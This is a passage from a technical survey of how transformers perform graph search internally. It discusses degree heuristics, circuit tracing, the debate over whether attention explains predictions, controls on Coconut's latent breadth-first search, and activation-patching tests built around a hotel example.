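Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the vectors must have more dimensions than the graph has edges. On graphs with ten nodes, which have at most 45 edges, models with 64 dimensions learned the task but models with 32 didn't. Models with 32 dimensions succeeded when graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges but failed when the limit was 35. These results confirm the prediction, but other procedures that store every edge separately might need a similar number of dimensions.

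### When training favours a node-degree heuristic

Some shortcuts don't need even an approximate map. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive a whole undirected graph and predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. Their exact results apply to a simplified transformer whose attention layers append their output to the existing vectors.

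The models receive the adjacency matrix A with each node also linked to itself. The entry for two nodes in Aᵏ is then positive exactly when they are at most k edges apart. An attention layer in the simplified model computes

(1/n) × ReLU(h W hᵀ) × h

where h holds the current vectors of all n nodes and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because h appears three times, a layer can combine three stretches of path. If h covers distances up to r, the output can cover distances up to 3r. Starting from single edges, L layers cover 3ᴸ edges: three with one layer, nine with two and 27 with three.

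Ye and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the L-layer model solves every graph whose diameter (the largest distance between any two connected nodes) is at most 3ᴸ. They also prove that if none of its weights are negative, the model fails on at least one graph with diameter 3ᴸ + 1. In experiments that allowed negative weights, the two-layer model was at least 99% accurate only for pairs of nodes up to nine edges apart, and the three-layer model only for pairs up to 27 edges apart. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine edges.

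The alternative to this procedure is a heuristic that predicts two nodes are connected if both have a high degree, meaning many edges. This works fairly well on random graphs, where such nodes usually belong to the same large component. It fails on two separate chains of ten nodes, because every inner node has two edges whichever chain it is on.

Which solution the model learns depends on the training graphs. If a graph is connected but its diameter exceeds 3ᴸ, the exact procedure misses the distant pairs, and the heuristic reduces the loss by predicting that every pair is connected. On disconnected graphs, the heuristic increases the loss by linking nodes in separate parts. Ye and colleagues prove that the heuristic disappears if these increases outweigh the reductions, which is more likely when the training graphs stay within the diameter limit. The proof assumes non-negative weights that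 treat all node labels alike.

In experiments, two-layer standard transformers trained on random 20-node graphs got almost every new random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains or two separate cliques (groups in which every node is linked to every other). The chains had a diameter of nine, so two layers should have been enough. More layers and a broad search over training settings didn't help. When graphs with a diameter above nine were removed from the training data, the same kind of model could solve the two chains and generalised better to the cliques.

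One-layer simplified models can cover three edges, but when trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most two, they didn't extend their procedure to longer chains. Including graphs at the three-edge limit in training was important, and a small share of graphs beyond it did little harm.

A model using the degree heuristic can ignore the path without matching names or positions in a map. It could attend broadly over the graph, as a model running BFS might, while only counting edges. Equalising the number of mentions, one of the controls for the star task, would remove this clue.

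### Merged edges and memorised neighbours

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) studies five-layer transformers that find paths or small patterns in graphs. It uses circuit tracing, which doesn't rely on attention weights alone. This method replaces a model's feedforward parts with transcoders, networks trained to imitate them with only a few features active at a time. Researchers can then trace which tokens and features contributed to a prediction.

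It reports two mechanisms. In one, "token merging", the model combines tokens that belong together in the graph. For a path 4 → 5 → 7, the trace for predicting 5 joined the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7). On sparser graphs, the model gathered many of the relevant edges in layers 1 and 2, while on denser ones it relied more on layer 3.

In this example, 5 is both a child of the start and the parent of the goal. One backward step, one round of path merging or a comparison of both ends would all need these two edges, so the trace doesn't show which procedure produced the merge. The trace does count against name recognition alone, because the edges share the node that the model has to predict. Traces of longer paths would be more informative, especially if they showed the order in which the model joined the edges.

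The other mechanism is "structural memorisation", the recall of edges from the weights. The training examples were parts of one larger graph, so the same edges could appear in many examples. Given just one node, a trained model could predict that node's neighbours. Some neighbours were recoverable from the embedding and the first layer, while others needed contributions from every layer. In a model with larger vectors, all the neighbours were recoverable from the embedding alone.

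Dai and colleagues also compared a model's use of memory with its use of the prompt. They trained the model on a ten-node graph, randomly removing 40 or 60% of the edges from each example. The model soon learned to find paths through the full graph from memory, but only gradually learned to stay within the edges listed in the prompt. With a 50-node graph, it also wrote paths that existed in the full graph but not in the prompt.

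Such mistakes are good evidence of memorised lookup, because the model follows a real edge that the prompt doesn't contain. Dai and colleagues studied small models whose examples came from a recurring graph, so their description of their two mechanisms as a unified account of graph reasoning is too broad.

### What early attention to the goal can establish

Because backward search also begins with the goal, early attention to it supports matching only if other predictions hold. There should be no ordered sequence of intermediate nodes, the number of layers shouldn't limit the distance, and the model should fail on structures that its stored facts or vectors don't cover. In the studies so far, these predictions have been checked only in part:

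| Study | Attention to the goal | Ordered intermediate steps | Limit set by layers | Unfamiliar structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nearly all, in a one-layer model | No room for them in one layer | Extra layers help little | Fails when training paths must be joined |
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Unavoidable, as the prompt names only the goal | Inferred from embeddings, not traced | Succeeds on branches of up to ten edges | Succeeds on new routes through a known graph |
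| Cohen and colleagues | Strong in the last of two layers | None found | Paths too short to tell | Succeeds on new graphs |

*ALPINE* is the most complete case of direct matching, because its attention patterns, extracted weights and failures all fit the same lookup. But its model has only one layer, so attention to the goal can't be called early or late. In Cohen and colleagues' models, the heads that attended to the goal's edges were in the last layer, after the first layer had built the vectors. Matching can therefore involve late attention to the goal, and a search can involve early attention to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the goal peaked in the middle layers rather than the early ones.

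The third prediction also applies only to some forms of matching. A memorised lookup or a geometry stored in the weights should fail on a new graph. A map built from the prompt needn't fail, and it would pass most of the controls for the star task, including new names and shuffled edges. Good performance on new graphs therefore rules out memorisation but not every form of matching.

It is hard to show on small graphs that a model has no depth limit. The longest possible path in the spectral study had nine edges, and Ye and colleagues' exact procedure can cover up to nine edges in two layers. That procedure had no causal mask and started with the complete adjacency matrix, so it may not fit into two layers of an ordinary language model. Still, the spectral model's success on short paths doesn't show that it avoided a search. A better test would use paths much longer than nine edges and vary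 the number of layers while keeping the vector size fixed.

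## Testing whether an observed pattern explains the answer

A model may attend to the right rooms in the right order and still get its answer some other way. To test whether the attention pattern explains the answer, researchers have to change the model's training or its internal activations and check whether the pattern and the answer change as predicted.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

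This problem is older than the work on graph search. In 2019, many language models still combined attention with a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention in such models doesn't explain their predictions. They reasoned that if it did, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing it should change the prediction.

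Jain and Wallace found that attention did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of importance, and that changing the attention did not consistently change the prediction. In text classification, the average rank correlation between attention and the gradient-based measure was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". When they shifted its attention to entirely different words, such as "was", the prediction stayed the same.

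Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen these alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same answer also doesn't show that the first set had no role.

Some of the tasks barely needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced attention to be uniform, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on medical records about diabetes. They then trained models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights, and gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with uniform ones, so the original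 weights contained information about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets, though, the alternative weights worked equally well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and the numbers from recurrent networks don't carry over to transformers. But Jain and Wallace's explanation for the weak correlations does apply to transformers. By the time attention uses a word's vector, the network has already mixed in information from other words. In a simpler model without this mixing, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.81.

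An attention depth profile can be misleading because a transformer mixes information between tokens from the first layer onwards. Suppose W's token and the comma after it both contain the fact that O is W's parent. A head that gives W a weight of 0.6 and the comma 0.1 retrieves the same fact as a head with those weights swapped. But the profile counts only the weight on W, so the second head would seem to attend little to depth 2.

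The uniform baseline is easy to adapt to graph search. Researchers can force the final token to attend equally to all the rooms at one layer and then measure accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, that layer's preference for certain rooms isn't necessary for the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared models trained from different random starting weights, which shows how much attention varies among equally good models. Training several models is practical for small transformers, but hardly for Llama.

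### Coconut and its apparent breadth-first search

A search pattern can look convincing before anyone runs the right controls, as it did in a model called Coconut. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut as an alternative to written reasoning. A language model normally turns its last vector into a word and takes that word as its next input. Coconut instead feeds the vector itself back in as a "continuous thought". Each thought takes one more forward pass, so the model gets extra sequential steps, as it does when it writes, but it doesn't have to commit to one node at each step.

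Training starts with written step-by-step solutions. Each later stage replaces one more written step with thoughts, beginning with the first. After two thoughts, for example, the model writes the third step. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles whose statements form a directed acyclic graph and whose solutions take up to six steps. Coconut answered more accurately than a model that wrote out every step. That model often invented edges or followed a path to the wrong node.

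Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words after a given number of thoughts to see what the thoughts contained. They concluded that a thought can hold several possible next steps at once and that later thoughts gradually eliminate the wrong ones, as in breadth-first search.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed how this could work in a two-layer transformer. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

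t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) × Σ u(v), summed over all nodes v in V(c)

where V(c) is the set of nodes within c edges of the start and u(v) is the vector for node v. In the hotel, the first thought is the sum of the vectors for the lobby, O and G, divided by √3. The second thought contains all seven rooms. To get from one to the next, the first layer copies both ends of each edge to a marker after it. In the second layer, the thought attends to the edges whose parent it already contains and adds their children.

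Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model to identify which of two nodes was reachable in puzzles of three or four steps. It was almost always right. A two-layer model that wrote out its steps solved about 75% of the puzzles, and one with 12 layers solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%.

They also measured how much second-layer attention each edge received while the model produced a thought. Each edge's score is the sum of its attention across all eight heads, so it can exceed 1. Reachable edges start at a node that the search has already reached. Frontier edges are the reachable edges that start at the current frontier, and optimal edges are the frontier edges on the correct path.

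| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The higher attention to frontier edges fits BFS, but the higher attention to optimal edges doesn't, because BFS explores without regard to the goal. By step 4, an optimal edge gets 3.7 times as much attention as the average frontier edge, so the model must have some information about which branch is correct. Attention also varies a lot around these averages. At step 4, the standard deviation for frontier edges is 0.95, which is larger than their mean.

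The model may favor optimal nodes because training always showed it the correct path. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained another model to name a randomly chosen frontier node at each intermediate stage. This model was also almost always right and seemed to explore in a similar way, with optimal nodes again standing out. Training on the correct path therefore can't be the only cause of the preference. This comparison used the inner products between thoughts and node vectors, not attention.

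Both models were trained to output a node i edges from the start after i thoughts. The frontier pattern may therefore reflect that training, whether or not the models need the pattern to find the answer.

### Controls for recurrence and curriculum

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (June 2026), Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues tested this possibility with the same kind of probe that Hao and colleagues used. After one thought, they measured the probability the model gave to each child of the start node as its next words. After two thoughts, they did the same for each grandchild. The supposed sign of BFS is that probability is spread over several nodes at first and then concentrates on those that lead to the goal.

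Several versions of GPT-2 were trained on ProsQA. The last two columns give accuracy in percent, first with the thoughts in place and then with them removed at test time.

| Model | BFS pattern | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Pause-as-thought | Yes | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | Inverted | 96.0 | 91.8 |
| CODI | Weak | 80.0 | 80.0 |
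| Written steps | No | 79.0 | – |
| Untrained on the task | No | 2.4 | – |

Pause-as-thought is the control for recurrence, which means feeding each thought's output vector back in as the next input. It goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but its thoughts are fixed tokens learned in training, so it feeds no vectors back. Since it shows the same pattern, the pattern isn't evidence that Coconut searches by feeding its thoughts back. The control doesn't rule out search altogether, because pause-as-thought could still search within GPT-2's 12 layers.

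The altered-curriculum model keeps the recurrence but changes the training schedule so that each training example has a 0.3 probability of coming from a different stage. Its probability on the candidates is high after one thought and falls at greater depth, the opposite of Coconut's pattern. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't produce Coconut's pattern, and a model can be 96% accurate without that pattern.

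The other models serve as controls for the probe. The model without training on the task gave the candidates almost no probability. If the probe had found a frontier there too, the result would have been meaningless. The model trained on written steps gave some candidates higher probability early but got worse with depth. CODI, which also feeds vectors back but learns from its own written solutions without Coconut's staged training, showed only a weak version of the pattern. These comparisons suggest that the staged training is the main source of the pattern.

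Removing the thoughts barely changed accuracy, except in the model with the inverted pattern. The same removal reduced Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the test can detect an effect. Aswal and colleagues also ran the graph models on a different puzzle and restored activations from the original one. Restoring the prompt's activations brought back much of the original output, while restoring those of the thoughts did almost nothing.

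This is strong evidence that the probe's pattern isn't how the 12-layer model solves ProsQA. It is weaker evidence against Zhu and colleagues' account, because Aswal and colleagues didn't repeat the attention measurements or test a two-layer model. Without any intermediate steps, a two-layer model solved only about 75% of Zhu and colleagues' puzzles, so the thoughts probably help there. If a two-layer pause-as-thought model failed where Coconut succeeded, that would support the claim that feeding thoughts back lets the model search further.

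### An intervention procedure for the hotel

Controls like these require training new models. For an existing model, researchers can change its activations while it answers and compare the effects with each account's predictions.

The hotel works for this if the description also includes the separate building from the Llama discussion, where a garage connects to K, and K connects to R and S. The question comes before the description and asks whether someone can get from the lobby to W. The right answer is "Yes" for W and "No" for R. Let s be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", before the softmax. Then

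effect = (s for W − s after the change) / (s for W − s for R)

An effect of 0 means that the change left s the same, and 1 means that it shifted s as much as asking about R instead of W would. If s is 3 for W, −3 for R and 0 after the change, the effect is 0.5.

The procedure makes four kinds of change, each in one layer after another:

1. Patch the goal by replacing the vector at W in the question with the vector at R from the prompt about R.
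2. Patch an intermediate node. In a second prompt, the lobby and the garage trade places in the description, so that O's parent is the garage. Replace O's vector with the one from this prompt. O's name and position stay the same, and only what the model has stored about its surroundings changes.
3. Remove an edge by erasing the information that O is W's parent from W's vector or, in a separate run, the information that the lobby is O's parent from O's vector.
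4. Disable the heads that attend to the goal by blocking their view of W in the question.

| Change | Backward chaining | BFS | Path merging | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal patched | "No"; final token retrieves K instead of O | "No"; stored search results stay the same | "No"; stored sets stay the same | "No"; neither O nor K plays a part |
| O patched | "No" | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |
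| O patched, W's original vector restored | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Edge erased in later and later layers | O → W stops mattering first | lobby → O stops mattering first | Both stop mattering together | Neither matters, or both stop together |
| Early goal heads disabled | Search can't start | Search continues without the goal | Merging continues without the goal | Comparison fails if it is early |

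The goal patch mainly checks that the setup works, because every account predicts the same answer. Sheshadri and colleagues' goal patching had the same limitation. What the final token retrieves after the patch is more informative. The layer at which the patch stops having an effect isn't decisive, since a model may copy the goal early and only use it much later.

Patching O distinguishes direct matching from the other methods if the patch comes before the model uses O. Restoring W's vector then distinguishes backward chaining from path merging. In path merging, W's vector already contains the lobby, so the final token can read the correct answer there. In backward chaining, the final token reads O and follows the false edge to the garage. The prediction for BFS assumes that the model marks each room as reached at that room's token. Researchers would still have to change the start to tell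 BFS from path merging.

Erasing edges tests the order of the search more directly than examining attention does, because it shows when the model last needs each edge. Backward chaining uses O → W before lobby → O, while BFS uses them in the opposite order. Path merging joins both in one round. Direct matching ignores the edges if it compares names, but if it builds a map from the prompt, it needs them until the map is complete. With only two edges, a small difference in timing could be accidental, so the three-edge star is better for this test.

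Each change also needs a control that should leave the answer unchanged. Researchers could erase the edge from G to V, patch O's vector from a prompt with the same edges, or disable an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

### Editing the map of a maze

Some interventions of this kind have worked, though not all of them test search. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) changed the maze edges stored in two small six-layer transformers that wrote paths through loop-free mazes. One model, named Stan, used learned position vectors and solved 96.6% of the mazes. The other, Terry, used rotary position embeddings and solved 94.3%.

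The prompt listed the maze's connections, each followed by a semicolon. Some or all of the heads in the first layer copied the connected cells to the semicolon, much as Coconut's first layer does with its edge markers. Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few active features. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan represented a connection by combining a specific feature with a general one.

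Switching on the feature for a connection could make a model act as if the maze contained that connection. In one example, the model Terry produced a route through a connection that wasn't in the prompt. Spies and colleagues tested each connection on 200 mazes and found that adding connections worked better than removing them. For the model Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. Removing one never worked, because those tests used prompts with more connections than Stan could handle.

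These results show that the models use a stored map, which rules out answering from the goal's name alone. They don't show the order of search or how the model represents the goal, because BFS, backward chaining, path merging and comparison based on a map all need the edges. For the hotel, the results also suggest adding a false edge as well as erasing a real one, because if erasing an edge has no effect, the model may just have another copy of it.

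### Steering written search

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on the hotel study, intervened on a model while it reasoned in writing. They grouped the internal vectors of Microsoft's Phi-4 into 50 clusters as it solved problems, and inferred from the surrounding text what the model was doing in each cluster. For a given cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads to get a "primitive vector", and added this to the residual stream while the model worked on a new problem.

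The main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One vector came from a cluster where the model was choosing the nearest city as the next stop. Adding it raised the share of routes built that way by up to 56%. A vector for generating routes raised the number of different routes the model tried by up to 144%, but it raised the share of nearest-city routes by only 5%.

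The vectors' effects on how the model searches in writing are partly specific, but less so than these examples suggest, because the nearest-city vector also increased the number of routes by 72%. Each figure is the largest effect across several layers and strengths, so it overstates the typical effect.

AlgoTrace provides evidence about the search strategies a model writes out, but not about search within a single forward pass or how a model represents its goal. Adding a vector can show that it produces a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. Subtracting the vector is a better test of whether the model does. When Lippl and colleagues subtracted the vector for calculating distances, the model became less likely to calculate them.

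### Redirecting the next sub-goal

The most precise intervention on goals comes from programming tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four operations, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, to program in order. They found 122 attention heads in layers 28 to 55 of 64 whose outputs encode the next operation. When they transferred these outputs to a prompt in another programming language, the model carried out the operation from the first prompt in up to 96% of cases.

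They also changed what these heads read. In one experiment, two prompts had the same completed operations but different next ones. From that point on, a larger set of 250 heads read the task description from the other prompt, while the remaining heads still read the original one. The model switched to the other prompt's operation in about 94% of cases.

In a further experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what the heads attended to by replacing their queries with queries from a prompt in which the next operation was already finished. The model then skipped that operation in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when they replaced the queries of random heads.

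This is good evidence that the heads represent the model's next goal and influence its behaviour, but not that the model searches a graph, because the prompt lists the operations and the model only has to find the next unfinished one. The technique would still be useful for the hotel. Researchers could make a few heads read R as the goal while all others still read W, then check whether this redirects the later search from O to K.

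### Backup heads

Disabling a component may have no effect because another one takes over. When Sen Sharma and colleagues hid the task from the 122 goal heads, the model still carried out most of the operations. Hiding it from 250 heads sharply reduced the model's success. The 122 heads were enough to keep performance largely intact when the next operation was hidden from nearly all the other heads in the upper layers, so the first result doesn't mean that they are unimportant.

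Removing Coconut's thoughts has the same problem, because a model that answers correctly without them may still have used them when they were present. Aswal and colleagues therefore also restored the thoughts' activations in corrupted runs.

If either of two heads can supply the goal, the model fails only when both are disabled. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, so testing every pair would take a lot of computation, and testing every larger group would be infeasible. It is more practical to rank the heads by their attention to the goal and disable progressively more of them. Saparov and colleagues' extraction method changes one attention weight at a time, so it could also miss steps that have a backup.

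### Unnatural activations

An intervention can also put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. The answer may then change only because the model is no longer working normally. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised an early version of this concern when they objected to hand-picked attention weights.

Aswal and colleagues amplified parts of the thoughts by up to 100 times. On the graph puzzles, amplifying the directions that most affected the model's error changed the answers of Coconut and pause-as-thought much more often than amplifying random directions. This suggests the thoughts can influence the answer even though the models don't need them. On arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed answers about as often as amplifying the directions that most affected the error, so those changes are weak evidence about any particular direction.

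Patching from a real prompt is usually safer than setting a vector to zero or amplifying it, but it can still create contradictions. In the hotel test, O's patched vector has the garage as its parent, while the vectors around it still describe the original building. A change from "Yes" to "No" could therefore come from this mismatch. One check is to run the test in reverse. In a prompt where R is unreachable, giving K the lobby as its parent should turn "No" into "Yes". A mismatch alone is unlikely to change the answer as predicted in both tests.

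### Effects averaged over mixed strategies

A model may use different strategies for different prompts. Lippl and colleagues found two groups among Phi-4's answers to the travelling salesperson problem. In one, the model tried many routes, and in the other, it guessed a route and didn't improve it. An average over both groups would describe a moderately thorough search, which the model didn't do in either.

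Suppose a model in the hotel test chains backward on half the prompts and matches the goal directly on the other half. Patching O would have an effect of 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.5. A model that relies partly on O in every prompt could produce the same average. Aswal and colleagues suspect that averaging also hid an effect in their altered-curriculum model. Removing the thoughts lowered its accuracy by about four points, but restoring them in corrupted runs had no measurable effect on average.

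Researchers should therefore plot the effect for each prompt before averaging. If the effects form two groups, they should then find out what separates them, such as the distance to the goal or the position of the correct branch in the text. They could start with distance, because Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model used a different mechanism when the goal was far away.
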